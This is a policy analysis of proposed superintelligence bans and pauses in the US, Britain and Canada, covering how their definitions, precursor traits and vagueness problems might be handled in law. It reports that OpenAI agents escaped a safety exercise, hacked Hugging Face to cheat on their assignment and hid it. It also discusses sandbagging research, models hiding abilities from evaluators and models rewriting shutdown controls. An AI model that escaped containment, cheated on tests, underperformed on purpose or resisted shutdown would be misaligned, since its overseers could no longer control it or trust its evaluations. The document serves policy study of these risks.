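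Both men made their support depend on what others did, but Sanders's halt would start in the United States alone. To put pressure on other countries, the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to block sales of chips and other computing hardware for AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Probably no other country has all of these laws, so the bill would stop nearly all American exports of AI chips from the first day. Enforcement at home would be weaker because the bill sets no fine or prison term, though the Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

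IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* reported resistance in Congress and the Trump administration's support for rapid expansion. Some progressives also disagree with the halt. At an event with Sanders, described in *Slow this thing down* from Sanders' office, Ro Khanna said he preferred to "steer" AI and wanted data centers to grow with more renewable energy and better use of water. The Senate referred S. 4214 to the Commerce Committee, which also has Hawley's bill.

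### Research and voluntary standards

Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wants the government to pay for research into the dangers of AI. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes a bill that would fund grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers would develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman argues that companies have no financial reason to do this work.

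Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, and the bill's description cites the title of Soares's book. But the description says that the pause of 2023 did not happen, "nor is any future pause likely". The two men can agree on the danger and the need for research but differ on what Congress can achieve. Sherman's office gives neither a bill number nor a date of introduction, so anyone citing the bill should first check its status with Congress.

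The September 2026 bills followed a security incident in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios reports that they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such lapses. He later complained that executives had not answered most of his questions.

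Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September, according to Common Dreams. Its voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents might help a bank safely give an agent access to its accounts. But OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own test, so guidelines for deployment might not have covered the incident.

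That day, five Democratic state legislators from New York, Illinois and California also called the recent behaviour of AI agents alarming and urged tech companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The signatories of the 2023 letter had also appealed to companies first.

### Britain, Canada and Germany

In Britain, the demand for a ban reached Parliament largely through ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In December 2025, the Labour MP Alex Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal" and a regulatory regime to enforce it. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked the government to prevent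 the development of superintelligence in Britain and to promote an international ban.

More than 125 British lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign, according to the group's *Superintelligent AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the total at 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed.

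The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so it would be wrong to cite these 125 people as supporters of a ban. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, says success would mean official recognition of the threat, guardrails and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

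Fewer have asked for a ban. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

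ControlAI drew up the bill. Its May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ from the version before Parliament, but it shows how severe a ban the group wants. It would be a crime to develop a superintelligent system intentionally or recklessly, or to intentionally deploy or operate one. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally order the model destroyed. Good intentions would be no defence. The ban would also bind the Crown, including government laboratories, which would rule out Ball's authorised monopoly within Britain.

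On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had refused to support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without the government, very rarely become law because they lack government support and get little parliamentary time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Parliament's page for the bill should show whether it went ahead.

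British legislators have continued to call for measures short of a ban. On 18 November a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of a "power to stop". The next day Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, where he planned to call for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposed an international agreement on four guardrails, none of which prohibits superintelligence: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

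Canadian supporters have signed a stronger text, the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators backed it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, and one MP signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois members. In April 2026 the German version had only one named supporter, and its text still called on Canada to negotiate the regime.

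ControlAI has lobbied in Washington too. By March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Accepting a briefing is not the same as endorsing a ban, and the figure does not show whether the group influenced Sanders and Casar.

### Whether Sanders was first and what Ansari added

Axios described Sanders in September as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, which is defensible only if "prominent" and "outright" are both read narrowly. Don Beyer was serving in the House when he signed the 2025 Statement's call for a prohibition almost a year earlier. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, who had held high unelected office. All of them endorsed a ban that could end once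 its two conditions were met, whereas Sanders wanted a permanent one. It would be safer to call Sanders the first nationally famous elected official in the United States to propose a permanent ban.

Sanders reached that position in stages. In an earlier *Guardian* op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In March he quoted the 2025 Statement's call for a prohibition in a bill that did not prohibit superintelligence. He announced the ban itself six months later.

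Ansari added no new measure to Sanders's proposals. In September, Pinsent Masons had said the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to advance because it conflicted with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Ansari made her demand in November, the day after the Republicans lost that majority. Her post was also some evidence that the demand had support in the House beyond Casar, though one post cannot show how much.

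### What each instrument would stop

Suppose a company trains a much stronger model in data centers it already owns and uses it only internally, to do AI research. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the company would have to submit the model for testing but could continue regardless of the results. Under the data center moratorium, it could continue until it needed more or newer hardware. Sherman's program might give the company better ways to detect that the model had aims of its own, but would not require the company to use them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would at most give the company advice. The Sanders–Casar bill would make the work illegal if the model counted as superintelligent, and the bill's pause could stop the work earlier if the model counted as advanced AI.

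The moratorium would stop a company from building a data center to run a harmless translation service, while the other American bills probably would not. A halt on construction is easy to verify because buildings are hard to hide, but it is a poor way to target dangerous work.

| Instrument | Bill | What it would stop | What could continue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Release by developers that refuse to take part | Training, internal use, and release after testing | No action after referral to committee, as of June 2026 |
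| Halting construction | Sanders, S. 4214, and Ocasio-Cortez's House version | Building and upgrading AI data centers; most AI chip exports | Training and release with existing hardware | Senate bill referred to committee in March 2026; House version introduced in June |
| Research | Sherman | Nothing directly | All development and deployment | Introduction to be confirmed |
| Voluntary standards | Gottheimer–Lawler | Nothing that a company insists on doing | All development and deployment | Introduced in September 2026 |
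| Prohibition, with a pause | Sanders–Casar, S. 5493 | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development during the pause | Less advanced AI | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Prohibition | Sobel's British bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain | AI outside the bill's definitions | Government opposed; second reading set for 13 November 2026 |

In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were still preparing that bill, which is not one of these. Any American bill in the table that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it before the new majority can take it up.

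## Defining the system to be banned

To convict a company of building a superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to prove that its system is one. Philosophers and campaigners wrote the best-known definitions for arguments and petitions, where nobody had to decide a borderline case. The bills in Congress use similar language and would leave a court several questions to answer.

### Five definitions side by side

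The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to give "superintelligence" its current meaning. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom allowed that a network of computers could qualify, but he excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because a single person is better at many things, such as holding a conversation.

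The 2025 Statement defines superintelligence, in the paragraph of context above its demand, as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately, in which case the system would have to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at fiction. It could also mean everyone together, and outperforming the whole chemistry profession is much harder than outperforming its best member.

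Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence by three requirements, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. It must be able to work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to change its own functions in ways that could let it escape human control. The unofficial summary on CongressDocket gives the performance requirement as "superhuman", a higher bar than the bill's "match or exceed".

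Sanders and Casar's bill would ban a system that meets either of two definitions. The first compares the system with people, and the second covers systems that could disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar changed the first definition between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September, so the table lists both versions.

| Definition | Which humans | How many domains | Demonstrated or latent ability | One model or a team |
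|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The best in each field (1998); "humans" (2014) | Virtually all | Not stated | Either, if it works as one intellect |
| 2025 Statement | All humans, separately or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Not stated | Most | Both, if the modification is easy | Not stated |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Not stated | "A broad range" | Both, if the modification is easy | A "system", with no rule for teams |
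| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Not stated | Most | To be checked in the bill text | A "system", with no rule for teams |

The word "most" is hard to apply without a list of domains. A company's lawyer could name many tasks at which people still beat the model, such as judging whether a joke will work in a particular room, and a prosecutor could name just as many kinds of calculation at which the model beats people. Somebody has to set the list and decide how much each domain counts before anyone can say that a system exceeds people in most of them.

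Latent ability is a problem because a model's results depend on its tools, its instructions and how much computing power it may use on a task. Users often discover what a model can do months after its release. If the law counted only demonstrated ability, a company could comply by not testing its models. But companies could break the law unknowingly if it counted everything a model might do with better tools or a little more training. The law would also need to set a limit on "easily", such as a sum of money or a number of working days.

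Teams of AI agents also complicate the definition. More than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together in the July hack, and what they achieved is weak evidence of what one could do alone. A regulator who tested a single copy of a model could miss what a large group of copies can do. But if the law covers the group, it also has to specify who counts as its builder, because a customer might assemble a superintelligent team out of models that are each legal to sell.

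Bostrom's definition and the 2025 Statement's both require a system to exceed people by a wide margin ("greatly" and "significantly"). The bills set no margin, so a narrow lead would be enough. Some people in the industry mean something much more extreme. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A ban written for the system Wang describes would permit many systems that the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid.

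### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published for the announcement covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced version is narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it applies to a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti and Roll Call also describe systems that exceed human cognition, and neither mentions systems that match it.

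Three separate reports make it very likely that the sponsors dropped "match", but all three paraphrase the bill. The exact wording would have to come from the text of S. 5493 on govinfo, the government's site for official documents. That text would also show whether the sponsors kept the clause on easy modification. None of the reports mentions the clause, but journalists often leave such a clause out of a one-sentence account.

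The change matters most for AGI, which the word "match" would have covered. The 3 September wording would probably have banned some weaker systems too, since "a broad range" can be much less than "most". If the summary had been law, OpenAI's president would have come close to admitting a violation by saying, as Axios reported, that Astra might qualify as AGI. Under the introduced version, a company could build an AI that equals people at everything without breaking the ban on superintelligence. The company would still be subject to the bill's pause and would afterwards need a charter from the new department.

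Sanders and Casar may not have meant this as a concession to the industry. On 3 September Sanders's office also put out a statement about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes. So the office used both standards on the same day, and the later text may just be correcting a loose summary.

In practice there may be little room between matching people and exceeding them. AI models have very uneven abilities, so a model that equals people at a typical task will probably be far ahead of them at many others. A system might also reason only as well as a good engineer but work fifty times faster and run in ten thousand copies. If speed and numbers count as cognitive performance, AGI would exceed human ability as soon as it existed, and dropping "match" would change almost nothing. If only the quality of the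 finished work counts, the new wording would allow AGI, but only until a company improved it a little. A drafter who wants to allow AGI and ban superintelligence would have to say whether speed counts, and would probably need to add a margin like Bostrom's.

### Systems that could disempower humanity

The other half of the Sanders–Casar definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how well it does ordinary work. It could apply to a specialised AI that could run a biological attack from start to finish but was poor at law or literature. An AI that could only design the pathogen would probably fall outside this clause, which requires the ability to carry out the plan.

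The clause also does not require the system to have a goal of harming anyone, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its model follows instructions. That defence would work under Casar's own description, which depends on whether people can control the system.

The summary of 3 September added "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Undermining" the government is a much lower bar than disempowering humanity, and a prosecutor might argue that a good tool for mass disinformation meets it. Press accounts of the introduced bill don't mention the US government, but they do mention destruction, which the summary did not. If the phrase about the government is still in the bill, it would widen the ban considerably.

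"Disempowerment" is unclear. Most people would apply it to a sudden seizure of power, but Wang urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI, which could happen gradually and with everyone's agreement as companies and governments let AI make more of their decisions. Ordinary business software could contribute to such a handover. A drafter could exclude that software by requiring that the system be able to disempower people even if they resist.

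Nobody can test for this ability directly, because a successful test would cause the catastrophe. Evaluators can divide the ability into parts and test each one in a sandbox, a closed computer environment with imitation targets. They might check whether a model can copy itself to another machine, break into a defended network, raise money, persuade strangers to help or follow a plan for weeks without anyone noticing. Experts would then have to judge whether a model that can do these things could combine them in the real world, where governments would fight back.

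Even the partial tests carry some danger, as the July escape showed. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using computers with no outside connection, testing weaker versions of a model first and pausing training to retest the model whenever its abilities rise noticeably. These precautions take time, and cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic because evaluators cannot see how the model would use it.

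A low score is also hard to interpret. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models still did well on harmless questions. A company could use this method to hide an ability from a regulator, and a model with aims of its own might underperform without being asked. A regulator would therefore have good reason to stop work on a model that passes most of the component tests, but could not tell whether a model that fails them is harmless or has abilities the evaluators missed.

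For this reason, the disempowerment clause would work better as a ground for refusing permission than as part of the definition of a crime. A regulator can refuse a licence because the evidence is worrying, whereas a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that a system had a capability no one has observed in any system.

### Applying the definitions to the models of December 2026

A result from November 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproven since 1859. On that problem, Alpöge and Claude did better than all other humans combined. But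 it is one problem in one field, and a human expert guided the approach.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. Its organisers give AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and count how often the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

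Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The same work could therefore match "human" performance or fall short of it, depending on whether it is compared with a contractor's or an employee's.

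Bostrom's definition and the 2025 Statement's are easy to apply to these results. Despite the proof, no public model comes close to meeting either one. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would not do worse than freelancers on most of their projects, or worse than one small organisation's staff on every task.

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 meets the 23 September version of the definition depends on whose performance it is compared with. It does not outperform professionals in most domains, at least if freelance projects are a fair sample. The index counts ties as successes, so the model did better than professionals on at most 41.3% of projects. It probably does outperform an average adult in most domains. Few people without training could produce a usable architectural plan or animated video, and far fewer could contribute to a proof in number theory. The model would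 still do worse than an average adult at some things, but a prosecutor could make a serious case that it does better at most.

The prosecutor would have an even stronger case under the 3 September wording. A leading model matches or exceeds the performance of an average adult across a broad range of tasks, on almost any reading of that phrase. If the comparison is with professionals, the answer depends on whether success on two-fifths of freelance projects, plus exceptional mathematics, counts as a broad range, which the wording does not settle.

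Hawley and Blumenthal's definition resembles the 3 September version but adds requirements that make it harder to meet. A model that completes freelance projects without help can work alone for some time, though perhaps not for "long" periods. The July escape suggests that agents can get around human control, but not that they can do so by rewriting their own functions. In any case, if the comparison is with professionals, the definition is not met, because 41.3% is less than "most".

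| Definition | Compared with an average adult | Compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Does not apply (1998 version uses the best humans) | Not met |
| 2025 Statement | Does not apply | Not met |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Undecidable: self-modification is unproven | Not met |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Met | Undecidable: "broad range" has no number |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Probably met | Not met |
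| Sanders–Casar, disempowerment clause | Undecidable, whichever humans are the yardstick | Undecidable, whichever humans are the yardstick |

Some of these answers may not last. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 percentage points in about a year, and another ten points would take it past 50 percent. If the department used the index as its test, a model that was legal when Congress debated the bill could be close to the legal limit by the time the president signed it. The ban would also cover stronger models that companies are still developing, and these could be illegal even if the public models are legal.

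A drafter can remove much of the uncertainty by specifying which people the model is to be compared with. "The median qualified professional in each field" would be workable, because the government can hire such people and compare their work with the model's. "The best human in each field" would require testing the model against a handful of individuals, and "the average adult" would probably outlaw products that hundreds of millions of people use.

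### The government's other meaning of the word

A bill that used the word "superintelligence" without defining it would now face an extra problem, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed by Trump on 29 September, that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order uses the existing federal definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, including a spam filter. By the next day, the government's standards agency had put the new term in the title of its main page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017).

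Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change any statute. But it gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language on a federal definition of "super intelligence" and on changing references to AI in existing laws. Anyone drafting a ban that relies on the federal definition should check whether Congress has received a proposal.

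Others are keeping the older usage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, promised that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence", Giella reports. Nobody has defined how close a model must be to qualify, either.

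The Sanders–Casar bill contains its own definition, and courts normally apply a statute's definition over the meaning a word has elsewhere. The risk is greater for a short bill or an amendment that copies a phrase like Ansari's. The safest course is to replace the disputed word in the operative sections with a neutral label, such as "prohibited system", and define it in full.

### Whether the term is too vague for criminal law

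Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. Courts derive this rule, known as the void-for-vagueness doctrine, from the guarantee of due process. Because the Sanders–Casar bill provides for prison terms, courts would examine its definition more strictly than they would if it carried only civil fines.

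*Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926) is the classic case. Oklahoma had made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Supreme Court struck the law down because employers paid many different rates and nobody could say where a locality ended. "Human cognitive performance" across "most domains" has much the same defects, because people perform at many different levels and nobody can say where one domain ends and another begins.

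In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. It required judges to imagine a typical version of a crime and guess how dangerous it would be. A jury applying the disempowerment clause would also have to guess at events that had not happened. The comparison is imperfect because the jury would be judging a real system. The Court also said it did not doubt that laws applying a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did are constitutional.

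Critics also complain that the bill is too broad, which is a separate fault from vagueness because a clear law can still ban too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) claims in its subheading that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That objection fits the bill's precursor characteristics, the listed traits that could lead to superintelligence, better than its definition of superintelligence.

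Supporters of a ban can answer that criminal statutes often depend on questions of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, even though a business might have to guess whether a jury would find its conduct unreasonable. Federal drug law treats a new chemical as illegal if it is "substantially similar" to a banned one and has a similar effect, among other conditions. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court held that prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew about the substance, and said this requirement reduces any vagueness.

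An agency can then make the standard precise. The Drug Enforcement Administration publishes lists of banned substances, so most defendants never need to argue about whether a substance is similar to a banned one. A Department of AI could likewise publish a set of tests, with the human scores to beat and the computing budget for each, and tell a company in advance whether its plans would violate the ban. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, partly because companies can consult the rules and ask the regulator what they mean.

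Congress would have to give the department this power expressly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but Congress can still authorise an agency to define a particular term. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill offers a model, though for "advanced" AI rather than superintelligence. According to CongressDocket, the Secretary of Energy could write a new definition by rule, which would replace the statutory one only if Congress approved. This process is slower than ordinary rulemaking, but it keeps unelected officials from widening a crime on their own.

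The reply has merit, but drugs are easier to define than intelligence. Chemists can identify a molecule, and testing does not change it. A department testing AI would have to invent its measurements, replace them as models improved and watch for companies that trained their models to score just under the limit. In the months before the department issued its first rules, prosecutors would have only the statute's own definition of superintelligence. They could probably rely on the pause instead, because it would begin at once and sets a numerical limit on training compute.

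Another difficulty is that a developer may not find out what a system can do until training is over. A requirement of intent or recklessness, as in ControlAI's British draft, would help. A company that followed the department's tests and was surprised by the result would have a defence if it stopped and reported what it had found, but a company that ignored warning signs would not.

A drafter could combine these pieces by banning any system that outperforms the median qualified professional in more than a stated share of occupations. Evaluators would run the system with the best available tools and as many copies as a fixed budget allows. The Labor Department's O*NET database, which describes the work done in roughly a thousand occupations, could supply the list. The department would choose the tasks and update them by rule. This definition would survive a vagueness challenge much more easily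 than the current wording.

The drafter would still have to pick the share. At 50%, the ban would take effect at about the level of AGI, and on current trends it could cover commercial products within a year or so. At 95%, it would not cover those products, but by the time it applied to a system, a company would already have built one that was better than professionals at nearly everything, including AI research.

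## Setting limits that apply before superintelligence exists

A ban on superintelligence alone applies only once somebody has built it. Supporters of a ban doubt that officials could then order the company to delete the system, so they want the law to apply earlier, at a point an inspector can recognise. Drafters have used two kinds of trigger: traits that a model shows in testing or use, and the amount of computing used to train it.

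### Why a ban on the finished system may come too late

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, describes a hypothetical company whose internal model outperforms its best engineers at improving AI. The company would have a strong incentive to let the model take over the research. The model's successors might then improve so quickly that people permanently lost control of them. A court could punish the executives afterwards, but it could not restore that control.

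Outsiders might learn of such a model late. Rep. George Whitesides's office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the most advanced systems at the largest labs are not always the ones the public sees, and that no federal agency had seen in advance an AI system that escaped its test environment the month before.

How much warning there would be depends on how much progress extra research effort produces. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the usual model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let *r* be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. A first doubling of six months would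 be followed by doublings of about four and three months, and any number of doublings, including the first, would fit within 21 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Nobody has measured *r* well. The model also leaves out the time that experiments take on a limited number of chips, which would slow the loop. Even so, Congress often needs more than 21 months to pass a law, so a drafter who thinks the faster case is at all likely has reason to act on early signs. But an early trigger also stops some systems that would never have become dangerous, and Ball would add that it stops people from learning from them.

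### Six traits, any one of which is enough

The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Deployment includes use inside the company that made the system.

Press accounts name five of the six capabilities. Reason quotes the one on AI research and mentions hacking, and Roll Call adds help with weapons design, deception and self-modification. The bill's text on govinfo should give the sixth. Resisting shutdown is a fair guess, because the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which Sen. Sanders's office issued three weeks before the bill, gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous capability.

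| Trait | A system the sponsors probably have in mind | A much less worrying system that might count |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | A model that designs and trains its successor | Software that picks the best settings for a small image classifier |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July | A tool that a bank uses to attack its own network and find the holes |
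| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A model that coaches an amateur through making a pathogen | A model that predicts which drug candidates are poisonous |
| Deceiving humans | A model that hides its abilities from evaluators | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | A model that rewrites its own shutdown controls | A spam filter that adjusts itself when users mark messages |
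| Sixth trait | To be checked in the text of S. 5493 | To be checked in the text of S. 5493 |

Pluribus, a real poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker, partly by bluffing. Its training cost about $150 in rented computing. Whether a law like this would ban Pluribus depends on how "could lead to" applies to the six listed traits. If Congress has declared that all six could lead to superintelligence, a prosecutor only has to show that Pluribus deceives people. If the prosecutor must also prove that this program's kind of deception could lead to superintelligence, the ban wouldn't cover Pluribus.

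The second reading spares harmless systems, but it makes a jury guess at the future of a technology, the kind of guess that troubled the Supreme Court in *Johnson*. Also, if the definition introduces the six traits with "including", a court could add a seventh, such as very good long-term planning. A criminal statute would be safer with "means" and a closed list.

There is good reason to apply the one-trait rule to a model that can automate AI research. Such a model may help build successors that have the other abilities, so waiting for a second trait could mean acting too late. The argument is much weaker for a simple program that deceives or modifies itself. A drafter could keep the rule for the research trait and require the others to appear in combination, or apply the whole list only to models above a certain size.

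An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, apparently Brad Sherman's, narrows the traits in another way. Its list includes "recursively self-improving AI, hacking, or verifiable deception to achieve uncontrollable goals". The phrase "to achieve uncontrollable goals" would exclude a poker program, whose only goal is to win at poker. It might not exclude the bank's tool, because it is unclear whether the phrase applies to hacking as well as deception. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 calls for studying similar traits. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Secretary of Energy's plan for permanent oversight would have to include an analysis of "weaponization potential, self-replication capabilities, scheming" and other behaviour that the tests reveal.

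A drafter also has to decide whether safeguards count. The research trait begins with "the capacity to", and a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the capacity to do so. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such weapons. Under a rule about capacity, those protections would not count. That makes sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can often remove its refusals with a little extra training. For a model that runs only on the company's own computers, the law could require tests of the version customers use and separately require the company to protect the weights from theft.

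### How the research trait fits the evidence

The research trait matters most for the argument about a late ban, and it can be tested against the most evidence. Reason quotes it as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A court would have to decide whether "automate" means doing the whole process or any part of it, and how much faster research must go to count as "greatly" accelerated.

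Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect them to manage, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI can do.

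Both companies have models with the trait if "automate" includes automating parts of the process, but neither figure is close to automation of the whole process.

Acceleration is harder to measure. On 5 November, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic. Reason reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. On a simple reading, AI accounted for more than half of the extra speed and would by itself have made progress at least one and a half times as fast. It is unclear whether that counts as "greatly", but a prosecutor would cite it as evidence.

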